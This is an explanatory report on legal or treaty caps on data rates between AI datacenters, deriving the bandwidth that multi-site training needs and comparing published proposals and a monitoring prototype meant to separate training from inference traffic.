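# Fixed or compute-proportional limits on links between AI datacenters

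## What a link cap is and the forms its limit can take

A link cap is a legal or treaty limit on how fast data may travel between AI datacenters. It appears in proposals to slow or supervise the training of very large AI models, usually alongside a ceiling on how much computing power one location may hold. A developer could get around that ceiling alone by building several smaller datacenters, connecting them with optical fiber and training a single model on all of them together. A strict enough cap on the fiber links would remove most of the datacenters' value for training one model together, while still letting them do useful work separately.

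How strict a cap is depends on its size and on whether it is fixed or grows with the number of chips. A fixed limit of 100 gigabits per second for every datacenter equals a limit of 10 megabits per second per chip at a datacenter with 10,000 chips. At a datacenter with a million chips, the per-chip limit is a hundred times looser than the fixed one.

### Chips, sites and data rates

AI developers train models on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The usual measure of their speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations they perform per second. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point, runs at about 990 trillion FLOP/s, based on figures in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman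 AI. A thousand H100s therefore reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

A site is one datacenter campus, which a rule on compute per location counts as a single unit however many buildings it has. Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in many buildings, with miles of fiber between them. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as functioning as a single machine. Treating the campus as the unit puts all those GPUs under one ceiling and leaves the fiber between the buildings outside the link cap. Treating each building as a unit would loosen the ceiling and bring the fiber under the cap. The company WhiteFibre sells customers the use of two datacenters 83 kilometers apart as one logical cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). Those are plainly two sites, even though customers use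 them as one cluster.

Network engineers measure data rates in bits per second, while people who work with models tend to use bytes per second. A byte is eight bits, so a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) carries 12.5 gigabytes per second. A model with 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 20 gigabytes (160 gigabits) at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over that link takes 1.6 seconds.

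### How several sites train one model

The simplest method is data-parallel training, in which every site holds a full copy of the model. The developer splits each batch of text among the sites, and each site works out how its share of the text would change the parameters. The sites then exchange these proposed changes, average them and apply the same average everywhere. If one site arrives at an increase of 0.2 for some parameter and the other at 0.4, both copies go up by 0.3. This exchange is called synchronization. In the ordinary method it happens once per batch, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* explains, and a batch may take only seconds. (Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in computing for AI.)

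Slow links delay training because every site has to wait for them. Epoch AI estimated that a 60-megabit-per-second connection, a typical internet upload speed, could synchronize a model of at most about 600 million parameters within ten minutes, which is tiny by current standards.

Inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, needs no such exchange, since one copy of the model can answer a request on its own. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, requires each copy to exchange something like 10¹¹ bytes per second with the others, while a group of 72 GPUs serving users needs about 10⁶. They also measured traffic between two machines with two GPUs each, which averaged roughly 1 gigabyte per second in training and 10 kilobytes per second in inference. That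 test was much smaller than a datacenter and measured traffic inside one cluster, not between cities, but a 100,000-fold gap leaves a lot of room for error. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* raises the idea of using this gap to slow training without hindering inference. A link cap applies that idea to the fiber between sites.

### Why a ceiling on each site may not bind

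If a developer has n sites, each with compute c, its total compute is n × c. A per-site ceiling limits c but not n.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 American sites of 300 to 800 megawatts each, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Synchronization would lengthen a hundred-day run by at most five days, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the price of the datacenters. A legal ceiling of one gigawatt per site would not restrict this plan, but a link cap would, because each connection between neighboring sites has to carry 6 petabits per second, or 6 million Gbps.

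This is a desk study, and nobody has built such a network. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get them, because long links add points of failure and require substantial engineering work. But a ceiling on site size would remove that option, so the current preference is weak evidence of what developers would do under one.

The same trick works against rules that count compute in other ways. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one run among several cloud providers so that each piece stays below a regulatory threshold. MIRI found a similar problem in its own draft treaty, under which an evader could spread thousands of GPUs across groups too small to require registration.

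### Training across sites today

Shortages of power and land already limit how large a site can be, and developers have responded by connecting sites. That is probably the best evidence of how they would respond to a formal limit on site size.

Google was early to train models across multiple datacenters. Its report *Gemini* (2023) describes training the largest Gemini model on groups of TPUs in different datacenters, with data parallelism between the groups. Glenn Lockwood's notes on *multicluster training* quote Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that the training used multiple sites, with several clusters at each. The Gemini Team used the method again for *Gemini 2.5* (2025), with 8,960-chip pods in multiple datacenters. Epoch AI describes these datacenters as nearby buildings, so a campus-based rule might count them as one site. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5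 on several clusters, but the distance between them is not public, as Kryś and colleagues point out.

Microsoft went further in November 2025, when it connected its new Fairwater datacenter in Atlanta to the first Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft says this is meant to let sites in different states work on one training job. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reason for building so far from the first site, and its *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. Neither text names a model trained across the two sites, so this is firm evidence that Microsoft intends to train across them and that the fiber works, but weaker evidence that it has finished a training run this way. Earlier in 2025, Microsoft put the capacity of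 its AI network at up to 400 terabits per second, which is 4,000 times a limit of 100 Gbps and one-fifteenth of a single link in Epoch AI's scenario.

Work on training across datacenters broadened in 2026. In April, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gbps, using a method that communicates far less than ordinary data parallelism. The model is small, but existing connections between datacenters can supply those speeds. In June, the standards arm of the UN's telecommunications agency received *Proposed use case for TR.ION-aiDC* (ITU, 2026), a paper on links for training frontier-scale models across several datacenters. By November, Google, Cisco and Marvell were all working on networks for clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators, which power and cooling limits push beyond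 single datacenters (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*).

As of early December 2026, public reporting shows no sign that any government has adopted a link cap. The United States came nearest with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it required cloud providers to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 Gbps. Bandwidth helped determine which clusters they had to report, but the order did not require anyone to slow a link. A further order revoked it in January 2025. American rules issued in November 2026 restrict who may use advanced chips and servers remotely, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature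 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that uses link speed as one test of whether separate chips form a single cluster, but they acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Four forms of limit

Write W for the data rate of a link, in one direction, and keep c for the compute at a site. A drafter can count c in accelerators, FLOP/s or megawatts; accelerators are easiest for examples. Let W₀ be a data rate that the rule names outright, k a data rate per unit of compute, and d the length of the link. The candidates are then:

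- Fixed limit: W ≤ W₀
- Proportional limit: W ≤ k × c
- Mixed limit: W ≤ W₀ + k × c, or W ≤ the lower of W₀ and k × c
- Distance-dependent limit: W ≤ g(d) × W₀, or W ≤ g(d) × k × c

In the last form, g(d) is a multiplier that changes with distance. It could tighten the limit on long links or on short ones, and there are arguments for each. Distance matters because it determines most of the latency, the delay before data arrives. Light in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so data takes at least 5 or 6 milliseconds to travel the 700 miles between the Fairwater sites in each direction.

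A rule that uses these formulas must also specify which site's c applies when the sites at the two ends of a link differ in size, and whether W limits each link or all of a site's links combined. If W limits each link, a site with a direct link to each of the others could send (n − 1) × W in total.

A hypothetical example compares a small pair of sites, with 1,000 accelerators at each end, to a large pair, with 100,000 at each end. W₀ is 100 Gbps and k is 10 megabits per second (Mbps) per accelerator.

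| Limit | Small pair | Large pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 Gbps (100 Mbps per chip) | 100 Gbps (1 Mbps per chip) |
| Proportional | 10 Gbps (10 Mbps per chip) | 1,000 Gbps (10 Mbps per chip) |
| Mixed, sum of the two | 110 Gbps (110 Mbps per chip) | 1,100 Gbps (11 Mbps per chip) |
| Mixed, lower of the two | 10 Gbps (10 Mbps per chip) | 100 Gbps (1 Mbps per chip) |

The fixed limit gives each chip in the small pair a hundred times the allowance of a chip in the large pair, while the proportional limit gives them the same allowance. Of the two mixed versions, the one that adds the limits together guarantees small sites a minimum, and the one that takes the lower limit holds large sites to a maximum.

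The effect on training depends on the model. Suppose the small pair trains the 10-billion-parameter model from before, the large pair trains one with a trillion parameters, and each batch takes 10 seconds to compute. Under the fixed limit, the small pair needs 1.6 seconds to send one set of updates, which is a minor delay. The large pair needs 160 seconds, so its chips sit idle for most of the run. Under the proportional limit, both pairs need 16 seconds.

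That equality arises partly because the model in the example grew exactly as fast as the number of chips. If the large pair trained a model of only 100 billion parameters, its updates would get through in 1.6 seconds under the proportional limit. A limit that treats every chip equally can therefore slow some training runs more than others, and the choice between the forms depends largely on how model size, computing speed and batch size grow together.

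### What a limit has to achieve

Even a slow link eventually delivers its data, so in practice a link cap stops multi-site training by making the extra sites not worth having. If two equal sites compute a batch in 10 seconds, one site alone would need 20, so the pair breaks even when synchronization adds 10 seconds. If synchronization adds 16 seconds, the pair takes 26 and the developer does better with one site. But Epoch AI notes that sites can ideally do part of the exchange while they compute. With complete overlap, the pair would need only 16 seconds, and the second site would be worth having again. A limit close to the break-even point can therefore fail if the developer overlaps synchronization with computation.

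The cap should also allow ordinary traffic, such as users' requests, backups and copies of finished models being sent to the sites that serve them. Some of this traffic is bulky. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that an otherwise compliant inference job exceeded their limit of 1 megabyte per second while loading its model. Such transfers can usually wait. A two-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to cross a 10 Gbps link, which is tolerable once a week but far too slow to repeat for every training batch.

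A limit can become stricter or looser as the technology changes. Ansari points out that the European Union's AI Act has a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. A fixed link cap would tighten as sites grow, since each doubling of the chips at a site halves the allowance per chip. But Kryś and colleagues report training methods that cut the intensity of synchronization, often by a factor of as much as 500, and with these methods a limit of any form would permit more than its drafters intended.

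Finally, an inspector has to be able to measure compliance. A fixed limit requires measuring only W, while a proportional one also requires a trustworthy figure for c. Cloud providers already log bandwidth use and the types of accelerator they allocate, according to Ansari, but those records cover only each provider's own customers and leave out privately owned hardware. The reading of W also depends on the period over which it is averaged. Sarbakysh and Moskvin took a reading every 15 seconds and averaged over five minutes, which turned the sharp bursts of synchronization into a flat line. A link that runs at 1,000 Gbps for one second in every ten averages 100 Gbps, so a cap has to specify an averaging period or limit the capacity of the installed equipment instead.

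## How much bandwidth training across sites needs

Setting W₀ or k in a link cap requires knowing what data rate training would use without a cap. For ordinary data-parallel training, that rate follows from how long the sites take to compute one model update and how much data they must exchange for it.

### Deriving the rate

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations: two in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and four in the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. An update that uses B tokens therefore costs 6 × N × B operations for a model with N parameters. If n equal sites each sustain c FLOP/s, the update takes them

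T = (6 × N × B) / (n × c) seconds.

Here c is the sustained speed, which is well below the peak on a chip's data sheet because accelerators spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's database of notable training runs lists sustained speeds between 17% and 55% of peak.

At the end of the backward pass, each site holds a proposed change, or gradient, for each of the N parameters. At b bytes per gradient, that is b × N bytes. Two bytes is a normal choice. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes rounding most gradients to 16 bits before the exchange, which halved the traffic.

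The sites then have to add up their gradients and share the result, usually with a ring all-reduce, which *Symphony* (2026) explains for a cluster. Each of the n participants splits its gradients into n equal chunks and passes one chunk at a time to its neighbor. After n − 1 steps, every chunk has been summed across all participants, and another n − 1 steps send the sums around the ring. Each site therefore sends 2(n − 1) chunks, or v = 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradients. The factor v is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and it never reaches 2. Google's paper *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) applies the same factor to exchanges between datacenters.

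Three more factors complete the formula:

- H is the number of steps each site takes on its own between synchronizations. In ordinary training H is 1, and low-communication methods raise it.
- q is the factor by which a developer compresses the gradients below b bytes. Without compression it is 1.
- s is the ratio of a model's total parameters to the parameters it uses for any one token. A dense model uses all of them, so s is 1. Sparse models use only a fraction.

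With s in the formula, N stands for the parameters in use per token, and the gradients take up b × s × N bytes. The sites have H × T seconds for each exchange if they can overlap all of it with computation. Dividing the data by the time gives R, the rate at which each site must send:

R = (v × b × s × n × c) / (6 × B × H × q) bytes per second.

N appears in both the data and the time, so it cancels. A model ten times larger has ten times as many gradients to send, but the sites also take ten times as long to compute them. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reaches the same result by calculating how many operations a training run performs for each byte that crosses the middle of its network. That ratio depends on the batch size and the bytes per parameter, but not on the model's depth or width.

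Model size doesn't affect how easy synchronization is when the number of tokens per batch is held constant. In the earlier example of two large sites, a smaller model made synchronization easier because every batch took 10 seconds of computation whatever the model, so the smaller model processed more tokens per batch.

### Two sites with 100,000 accelerators each

Take two sites with 100,000 accelerators each, and let every accelerator sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is about 40% of the peak for one GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems, which *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) puts at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Each site then has c = 10²⁰. The model is dense, the batch is 60 million tokens and each gradient takes 2 bytes. With v, s, H and q all equal to 1,

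R = (2 × 2 × 10²⁰) / (6 × 60,000,000) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² bytes per second.

That is about 8.9 terabits per second (Tbps), or 89 Mbps per accelerator. A model with a trillion parameters would send 16 terabits per update, with an update every 1.8 seconds. One with 100 billion parameters would send 1.6 terabits every 0.18 seconds, so it would need the same bandwidth.

Optical fiber can easily carry this much. Epoch AI's network design puts 64 channels of 800 Gbps on each pair of fibers, and 8.9 Tbps would need 12 of those channels. But a fixed limit of 100 Gbps would allow only about 1% of the required bandwidth, and a proportional limit of 10 Mbps per accelerator would allow about 11%.

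Changing one factor at a time shows how far the requirement can move:

| Case | Per site | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites of 100,000 accelerators, dense model, 60-million-token batch | 8.9 Tbps | 89 Mbps |
| Batch of 120 million tokens | 4.4 Tbps | 44 Mbps |
| 10,000 accelerators per site | 0.89 Tbps | 89 Mbps |
| Ten sites instead of two | 80 Tbps | 800 Mbps |
| Sparse model with s = 16 | 142 Tbps | 1,420 Mbps |

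Ten sites need so much more bandwidth than two because they finish each batch in a fifth of the time and have to exchange almost twice as much data, relative to the size of the model, before starting the next. Two small sites can train together even under a cap that looks strict, such as 100 Gbps. At 89 Mbps per accelerator, that is enough for about 1,100 accelerators at each site.

### How far below the requirement a cap must go

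R is the rate that keeps every site fully busy, but a cap has to be set below the break-even point, where two sites are no faster than one. If communication overlaps completely with computation, that point is R/2, or about 4.4 Tbps in the example.

With n sites the break-even rate is R/n, and dividing the formula by n removes most of the effect of adding sites:

R/n = (v × b × s × c) / (6 × B × H × q).

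The number of sites now matters only through v, which lies between 1 and 2. For sites of this size and a dense model, break-even is 4.4 Tbps with two sites and 8 Tbps with ten, and it stays below 8.9 Tbps however many the developer builds. A cap of 4 Tbps per site would therefore defeat ordinary training across any number of sites, provided that the developer keeps the same batch size and the cap covers everything a site sends.

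A limit of 10 Mbps per accelerator allows 1 Tbps here, less than a quarter of the two-site break-even rate. That is low enough to constrain ordinary training, but it leaves little margin against methods that synchronize even five times less often.

### A check against Google's rule for TPUs

How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online textbook by Google DeepMind engineers, derives a similar condition for groups of TPUs that exchange gradients over a datacenter network. It calls each group with fast internal links a slice. The network does not hold training back as long as

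tokens per slice > (FLOP/s per chip) / (network bytes per second per chip).

For the TPU v5p, the right-hand side is 4.46 × 10¹⁴ divided by 6.25 × 10⁹, or about 71,000 tokens. The formula for R, with v at its upper limit of 2 and b also 2, gives about 48,000, exactly two-thirds as much. The two calculations differ in how much computation they allow to overlap with communication. The textbook counts only the backward pass, which accounts for four of the six operations per parameter, because gradients do not exist until then. The formula for R also counts the next forward pass, on the assumption that the exchange can continue during it. R is therefore a lower bound, and the two-site example would need about 13 Tbps instead of 8.9 under the textbook's accounting.

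Developers get much of this overlap in practice. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes training runs at Meta that spread 100,000 GPUs over several buildings, with data parallelism between the buildings. The exchange for each layer starts as soon as that layer's backward pass ends and continues while the GPUs work on earlier layers. Meta has run jobs this way since it trained Llama 4, and the paper reports high GPU utilization.

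The textbook's condition is easily met in its example, where each TPU has 50 Gbps of network bandwidth. A 70-billion-parameter model trains on two TPU pods with a batch of 2 million tokens, so each pod gets a million, 14 times the minimum. A limit of 10 Mbps per chip is 5,000 times lower and raises the minimum by the same factor, to about 357 million tokens per site. Two sites would then need a batch of over 700 million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a model trained on 45 trillion tokens, gives a batch of 100.6 million.

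When Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips across the United States, it also tried ordinary data parallelism over the same slow links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that this ran more than 10 to 20 times slower. With 2-byte gradients and the eight groups connected in a ring, each group would have to send 336 gigabits per update, which takes over a minute at 5 Gbps. The paper calls the comparison somewhat contrived because nobody had tried to allocate more bandwidth, but a link cap would deliberately limit bandwidth in the same way.

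### Sparse models

Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Computation therefore depends on the number of active parameters, while synchronization depends on the total number, because a large batch of tokens uses practically all the experts and any change to an expert must be the same at every site.

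With s = 16, the two-site example needs 142 Tbps, or 1.4 Gbps per accelerator. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, so its s is about 33, though its maximum batch of 94.4 million tokens offsets part of the added bandwidth. Training such a model at the two sites would take about 184 Tbps, so a cap that is only moderately strict for a dense model would severely restrict this one.

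Developers can avoid part of the penalty by using pipeline parallelism, in which one site holds the first half of the model's layers and the other holds the second half. The sites exchange intermediate results for each token instead of gradients for each parameter, so adding experts doesn't change the traffic between them. Li and colleagues tested this on a Meta system with 128 H100s, where the connection between clusters had a sixteenth of the normal capacity. A model with 128 experts trained 49% faster when they used pipeline parallelism between the clusters than when they used data parallelism. In a separate test, a dense model trained faster with data parallelism between the clusters.

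For a rough estimate, suppose the two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, of which 62.5 billion are active, and each token's intermediate result is 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes. The sites together process about 530 million tokens per second, so the link carries about 85 Tbps in each direction. This is only about 40% less than the 142 Tbps needed for data parallelism. Unlike R, pipeline traffic does not fall with a larger batch, but it does fall when the model has more active parameters, because the sites then process fewer tokens per second. A drafter who relied on the full factor of s would overestimate how strict a cap is.

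### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's plan for 23 sites in the eastern United States applies the same arithmetic at a much larger scale. About 3.7 million GPUs would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates. Finishing in 100 days leaves just under 5 seconds for each update.

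The gradients amount to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). In Epoch AI's design, sites send them around the ring in both directions at once, splitting each site's traffic between its two neighbors, so each link carries slightly less than one copy of the gradients each way. Spreading that traffic over the whole step would take about 230 Tbps per link. The design provides 6 petabits per second, roughly 25 times as much.

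This is because Epoch AI makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that computation stops completely during synchronization, and allows only 5% of the step time, or 250 milliseconds, for the exchange. Sending the traffic in a twentieth of the time multiplies the data rate by 20, and the rest of the gap allows for propagation delay and some spare capacity. The data takes about 190 milliseconds to send and another 24 to travel around the ring.

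Epoch AI can allow this margin because the network is a small part of the total cost. About 120 pairs of fibers along the route cost $290 million, including installation, and the switches cost $120 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the datacenters and $150 billion for the GPU racks. Even the smallest site would have about 44 petabits per second of network capacity in its servers, several times what its two links require.

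So 6 petabits per second is what a developer would buy without a cap, and a regulator who mistook it for the minimum would set the cap far too high. Halving that bandwidth would add about 0.2 seconds to a 5-second step. At 230 Tbps, with no overlap between communication and computation, the 23 sites would run at half speed and still do the work of more than eleven sites. A cap of around 10 Tbps per link would make them no better than a single site if they fully overlapped communication with computation. With a fixed limit of 100 Gbps, one exchange would take three hours and the full run about 600 years.

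### What limits the batch size

All of these results depend heavily on the batch size, B. Doubling it halves the required bandwidth, so a developer facing a link cap would want the largest batch possible. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* assumes batches of about a million tokens and 12 bytes of traffic per parameter, and concludes that satellites could not train large models economically. With the two-site example's 60 million tokens and 2 bytes per parameter, the same formula gives 360 times as much computation per byte sent.

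Larger batches eventually stop helping much, though. The gradient from a few tokens is a noisy estimate of how the model should change, and averaging over more tokens reduces the noise. Once the estimate is good, extra tokens add little new information. The critical batch size is roughly the point beyond which increasing the batch takes much more computation but only slightly reduces the number of updates needed.

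Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, give this an exact form. Let Dmin be the fewest training tokens that can bring a model to a given quality, and Smin the fewest updates. They define the critical batch size, Bcrit, as Dmin/Smin, and find that their experiments fit

tokens needed = Dmin × (1 + B/Bcrit).

Dividing by B gives the number of updates, Smin × (1 + Bcrit/B). The two move in opposite directions:

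| Batch size | Tokens, as a multiple of Dmin | Updates, as a multiple of Smin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × Bcrit | 1.2 | 6 |
| Bcrit | 2 | 2 |
| 2 × Bcrit | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 × Bcrit | 5 | 1.25 |

Ordinary training needs at least Smin exchanges of the full gradients, however much extra computation a developer is willing to use, so a strict enough link cap can still limit it. But a developer who starts in the first row can adapt by moving to the second, which cuts the number of exchanges by two-thirds but requires 67% more computation. This could be attractive if a cap would otherwise leave the chips idle. A cap needs to be several times stricter than the break-even rate to remain effective despite this response.

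The critical batch size grows with the amount of training data. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that it rose roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens (an exponent of 0.47). When they enlarged the model without adding data, the critical batch size stayed the same. Bergsma and colleagues obtained nearly the same exponent with a different dataset and training setup, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the number of updates needed depends mostly on data and very little on model size. Earlier research had tied the critical batch size to how well the model performs, so the agreement among these three studies is useful, but they all used models far smaller than the ones a link cap would target.

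The absolute numbers are less certain than the exponent. Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch as the one at which training needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict (the first row of the table), while Bergsma and colleagues use the second row, so their critical batches can differ by a factor of five for the same training run. For the 33 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek-V4, Zhang and colleagues' fit gives 40 to 50 million tokens, about half the batch DeepSeek used. For 2,000 trillion tokens it gives roughly 300 million, compared with the 1.1 billion that Epoch AI extrapolated from Bergsma and colleagues. If the true figure were 300 million, the ten-gigawatt design would need almost four times the bandwidth for the same overhead.

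Such differences can greatly change conclusions. In Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, chips start to lose efficiency in training runs of around 2 × 10²⁸ operations, because batches do not grow fast enough to keep them all busy. With Zhang and colleagues' faster growth in batch size, that threshold rises to 3 × 10³⁰ operations.

If the square-root pattern holds as training runs grow, the bandwidth each site needs will grow more slowly than the compute. Suppose a developer uses 16 times as many accelerators for a run of the same length and follows the common rule of scaling the model and its training data equally, so each grows fourfold. The critical batch size then doubles. Because R is proportional to c/B, each site needs 8 times the bandwidth, but each accelerator needs half as much. Relative to the requirement, a fixed limit would become 8 times stricter,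 and a limit per accelerator would become half as strict.

A developer can reduce traffic further by training a smaller model on more data. Training a model a quarter as large on four times as many tokens takes the same computation, but it permits a batch twice as big and halves the total traffic. Many developers already train small models on more data than is most efficient for training, because small models are cheaper to run afterward. A link cap would give them another reason to do so, and they would not need a new training method.

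## Limits proposed so far and the traffic they were meant to spare

Four published proposals each give a data rate meant to separate large-scale training from ordinary use. For a site with 100,000 accelerators, the strictest cap scales to about 0.8 Gbps and the loosest to about 1.4 Tbps. Two such sites would need about 4.4 Tbps between them to break even on training a dense model together. The caps differ mostly because the proposals use different estimates of how much traffic inference needs.

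### Where the numbers come from

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats chips in separate places as one cluster if the bandwidth between their servers totals more than 25 Gbps, or if they work on the same job, whatever the bandwidth. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s come under international monitoring. Operators may exceed 25 Gbps if they accept monitoring.

According to MIRI, the drafters wanted a limit slower than AI hardware links but faster than almost any internet connection outside a datacenter, to prevent accidental violations. They did not calculate it from the needs of training or inference, and they describe many of the treaty's thresholds as best guesses. In April 2026, after simulating how an evader could train across many small unregistered groups, MIRI added a memory test that also brings under monitoring any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator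 memory (the total for 16 H100s). MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secret training on unregistered hardware and forces an evader to use five times as many groups.

Dividing 25 Gbps among 16 H100s gives about 1.6 Gbps each. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would get 156 Tbps, far more than ordinary training needs. Dividing the same 25 Gbps among all 100,000 gives only 0.25 Mbps each. The treaty isn't meant to set either limit, because it covers a site that large whatever the speed of its links.

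The other three proposals limit traffic into and out of small groups of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace this idea to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed a "fixed set", a few chips that have fast connections to each other but that their owner cannot easily connect to more chips.

The strictest number is 1 Mbps in each direction for a pod of 128 GPUs. (A pod is a small group of accelerators with fast internal links, large enough to run one copy of a model.) It comes from an illustrative calculation, also from 2024, which uses Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters:

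- In ordinary training, each pod sends about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s.
- If the pods synchronize 100 times less often and compress their updates by a factor of 100, this falls to 13.1 MB/s.
- In inference, 16 GPUs can read about 5,000 tokens of input per second, so 128 can read 40,000. At 17 bits per token, enough to identify any entry in a vocabulary of 128,000, that is 85 KB/s.
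- A limit of 1 Mbps is 125 KB/s, roughly 100 times less than the reduced training traffic and 1.5 times more than the inference traffic.

The second step is the most speculative. It multiplies two factors of 100 from separate experiments, one of which adapted an existing model instead of training a new one, and so assumes that the savings combine fully. This assumption is cautious, because if they don't, the limit slows training by more than a factor of 100. The inference estimate is less cautious because it leaves little spare capacity and relies on the speed of one 2024 system.

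Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mbps) between machines, based on their measurements. Their machines had two GPUs each, so this is 4 Mbps per GPU. They estimate that 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 would need 1.4 MB/s. The same limit would allow only 0.11 Mbps for each of those GPUs and cut their maximum output by about 30%. Under the proposed protocol, an operator who can show an unusual need may negotiate a higher limit.

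Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, recommends limiting a rack of 72 GPUs to 1 Gbps in each direction, averaged over a minute, in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026). That is about 14 Mbps per GPU. The company calculated this limit from the heaviest legitimate traffic it could identify.

| Proposal | Published number | Per accelerator | 100,000 accelerators |
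|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based calculation | 1 Mbps per 128 GPUs | 0.008 Mbps | 0.8 Gbps |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 72-GPU group | 1 MB/s per group | 0.11 Mbps | 11 Gbps |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, test machines | 1 MB/s per 2 GPUs | 4 Mbps | 400 Gbps |
| Lucid Computing | 1 Gbps per 72 GPUs | 14 Mbps | 1,400 Gbps |
| Scher and colleagues (a definition, not a cap) | 25 Gbps at 16 H100s | 1,560 Mbps | 156,000 Gbps |

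All the caps are below the two-site break-even rate of 4.4 Tbps, but by very different margins. Under the 0.8 Gbps cap, developers would have to cut their traffic more than 5,000-fold before a second site was worth having. Under the 1.4 Tbps cap, synchronizing a little less than a third as often would be enough.

Lucid Computing points out that the slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap of 10 Gbps per rack would slow training a tenth as much as a cap of 1 Gbps. For two sites with 100,000 accelerators each, the higher cap would not slow ordinary training at all, because it would total 14 Tbps and such training needs only 8.9 Tbps.

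### What the July 2026 prototype measured

The two test machines came from Microsoft's Azure cloud and held four A100 GPUs in all, with a 100 Gbps Ethernet link between them. A small program on each machine counted the bytes it sent and received while Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran several kinds of work:

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Further training of Llama 3.1 8B and a small sparse model | 1–3 GB/s on average |
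| Llama 3.1 8B, synchronizing every 500 steps | None, with spikes of 150–200 MB/s |
| Text answers | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Bursts further apart than for images, and less traffic overall |

The image test matters because a limit that suits text might have ruled out other media. Image traffic stayed within the limit, but the margin was small. Even at one request every two seconds, traffic peaked at 70% of the limit. Video was easier to accommodate because each clip takes so much computation that the machines send one only occasionally.

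Synchronizing every 500 steps cut the total data sent during training from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the traffic spikes still set off the alarm. A hard limit would also have made each exchange very slow. At 1 MB/s, sending the updates for Llama 3.1 8B, about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, would take over four hours.

An operator could try to hide short bursts in the 15 seconds between readings, so a second alarm went off if the total exceeded 2 GB in an hour, an average of about 0.6 MB/s. Counting total bytes is harder to evade than checking the momentary rate, and it would work equally well on a link between sites.

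The prototype shows that ordinary training and simple inference are easy to tell apart on a small system, but not that the limit would withstand a determined operator. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially spoofable. They did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model spends most of its training time generating attempts at tasks, or methods that train only a small part of a model. Both could involve much less traffic.

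They also left out some techniques companies use to serve models efficiently. One is to process a long input on one group of chips and generate the answer on another, which can produce more traffic than anything else in this section.

### What changes between a pod and a site

A pod limit is meant to prevent any training run that needs more than one pod, while a link cap does not restrict training within a site. The cap is much weaker when it applies to whole sites, even if the rate per accelerator stays the same.

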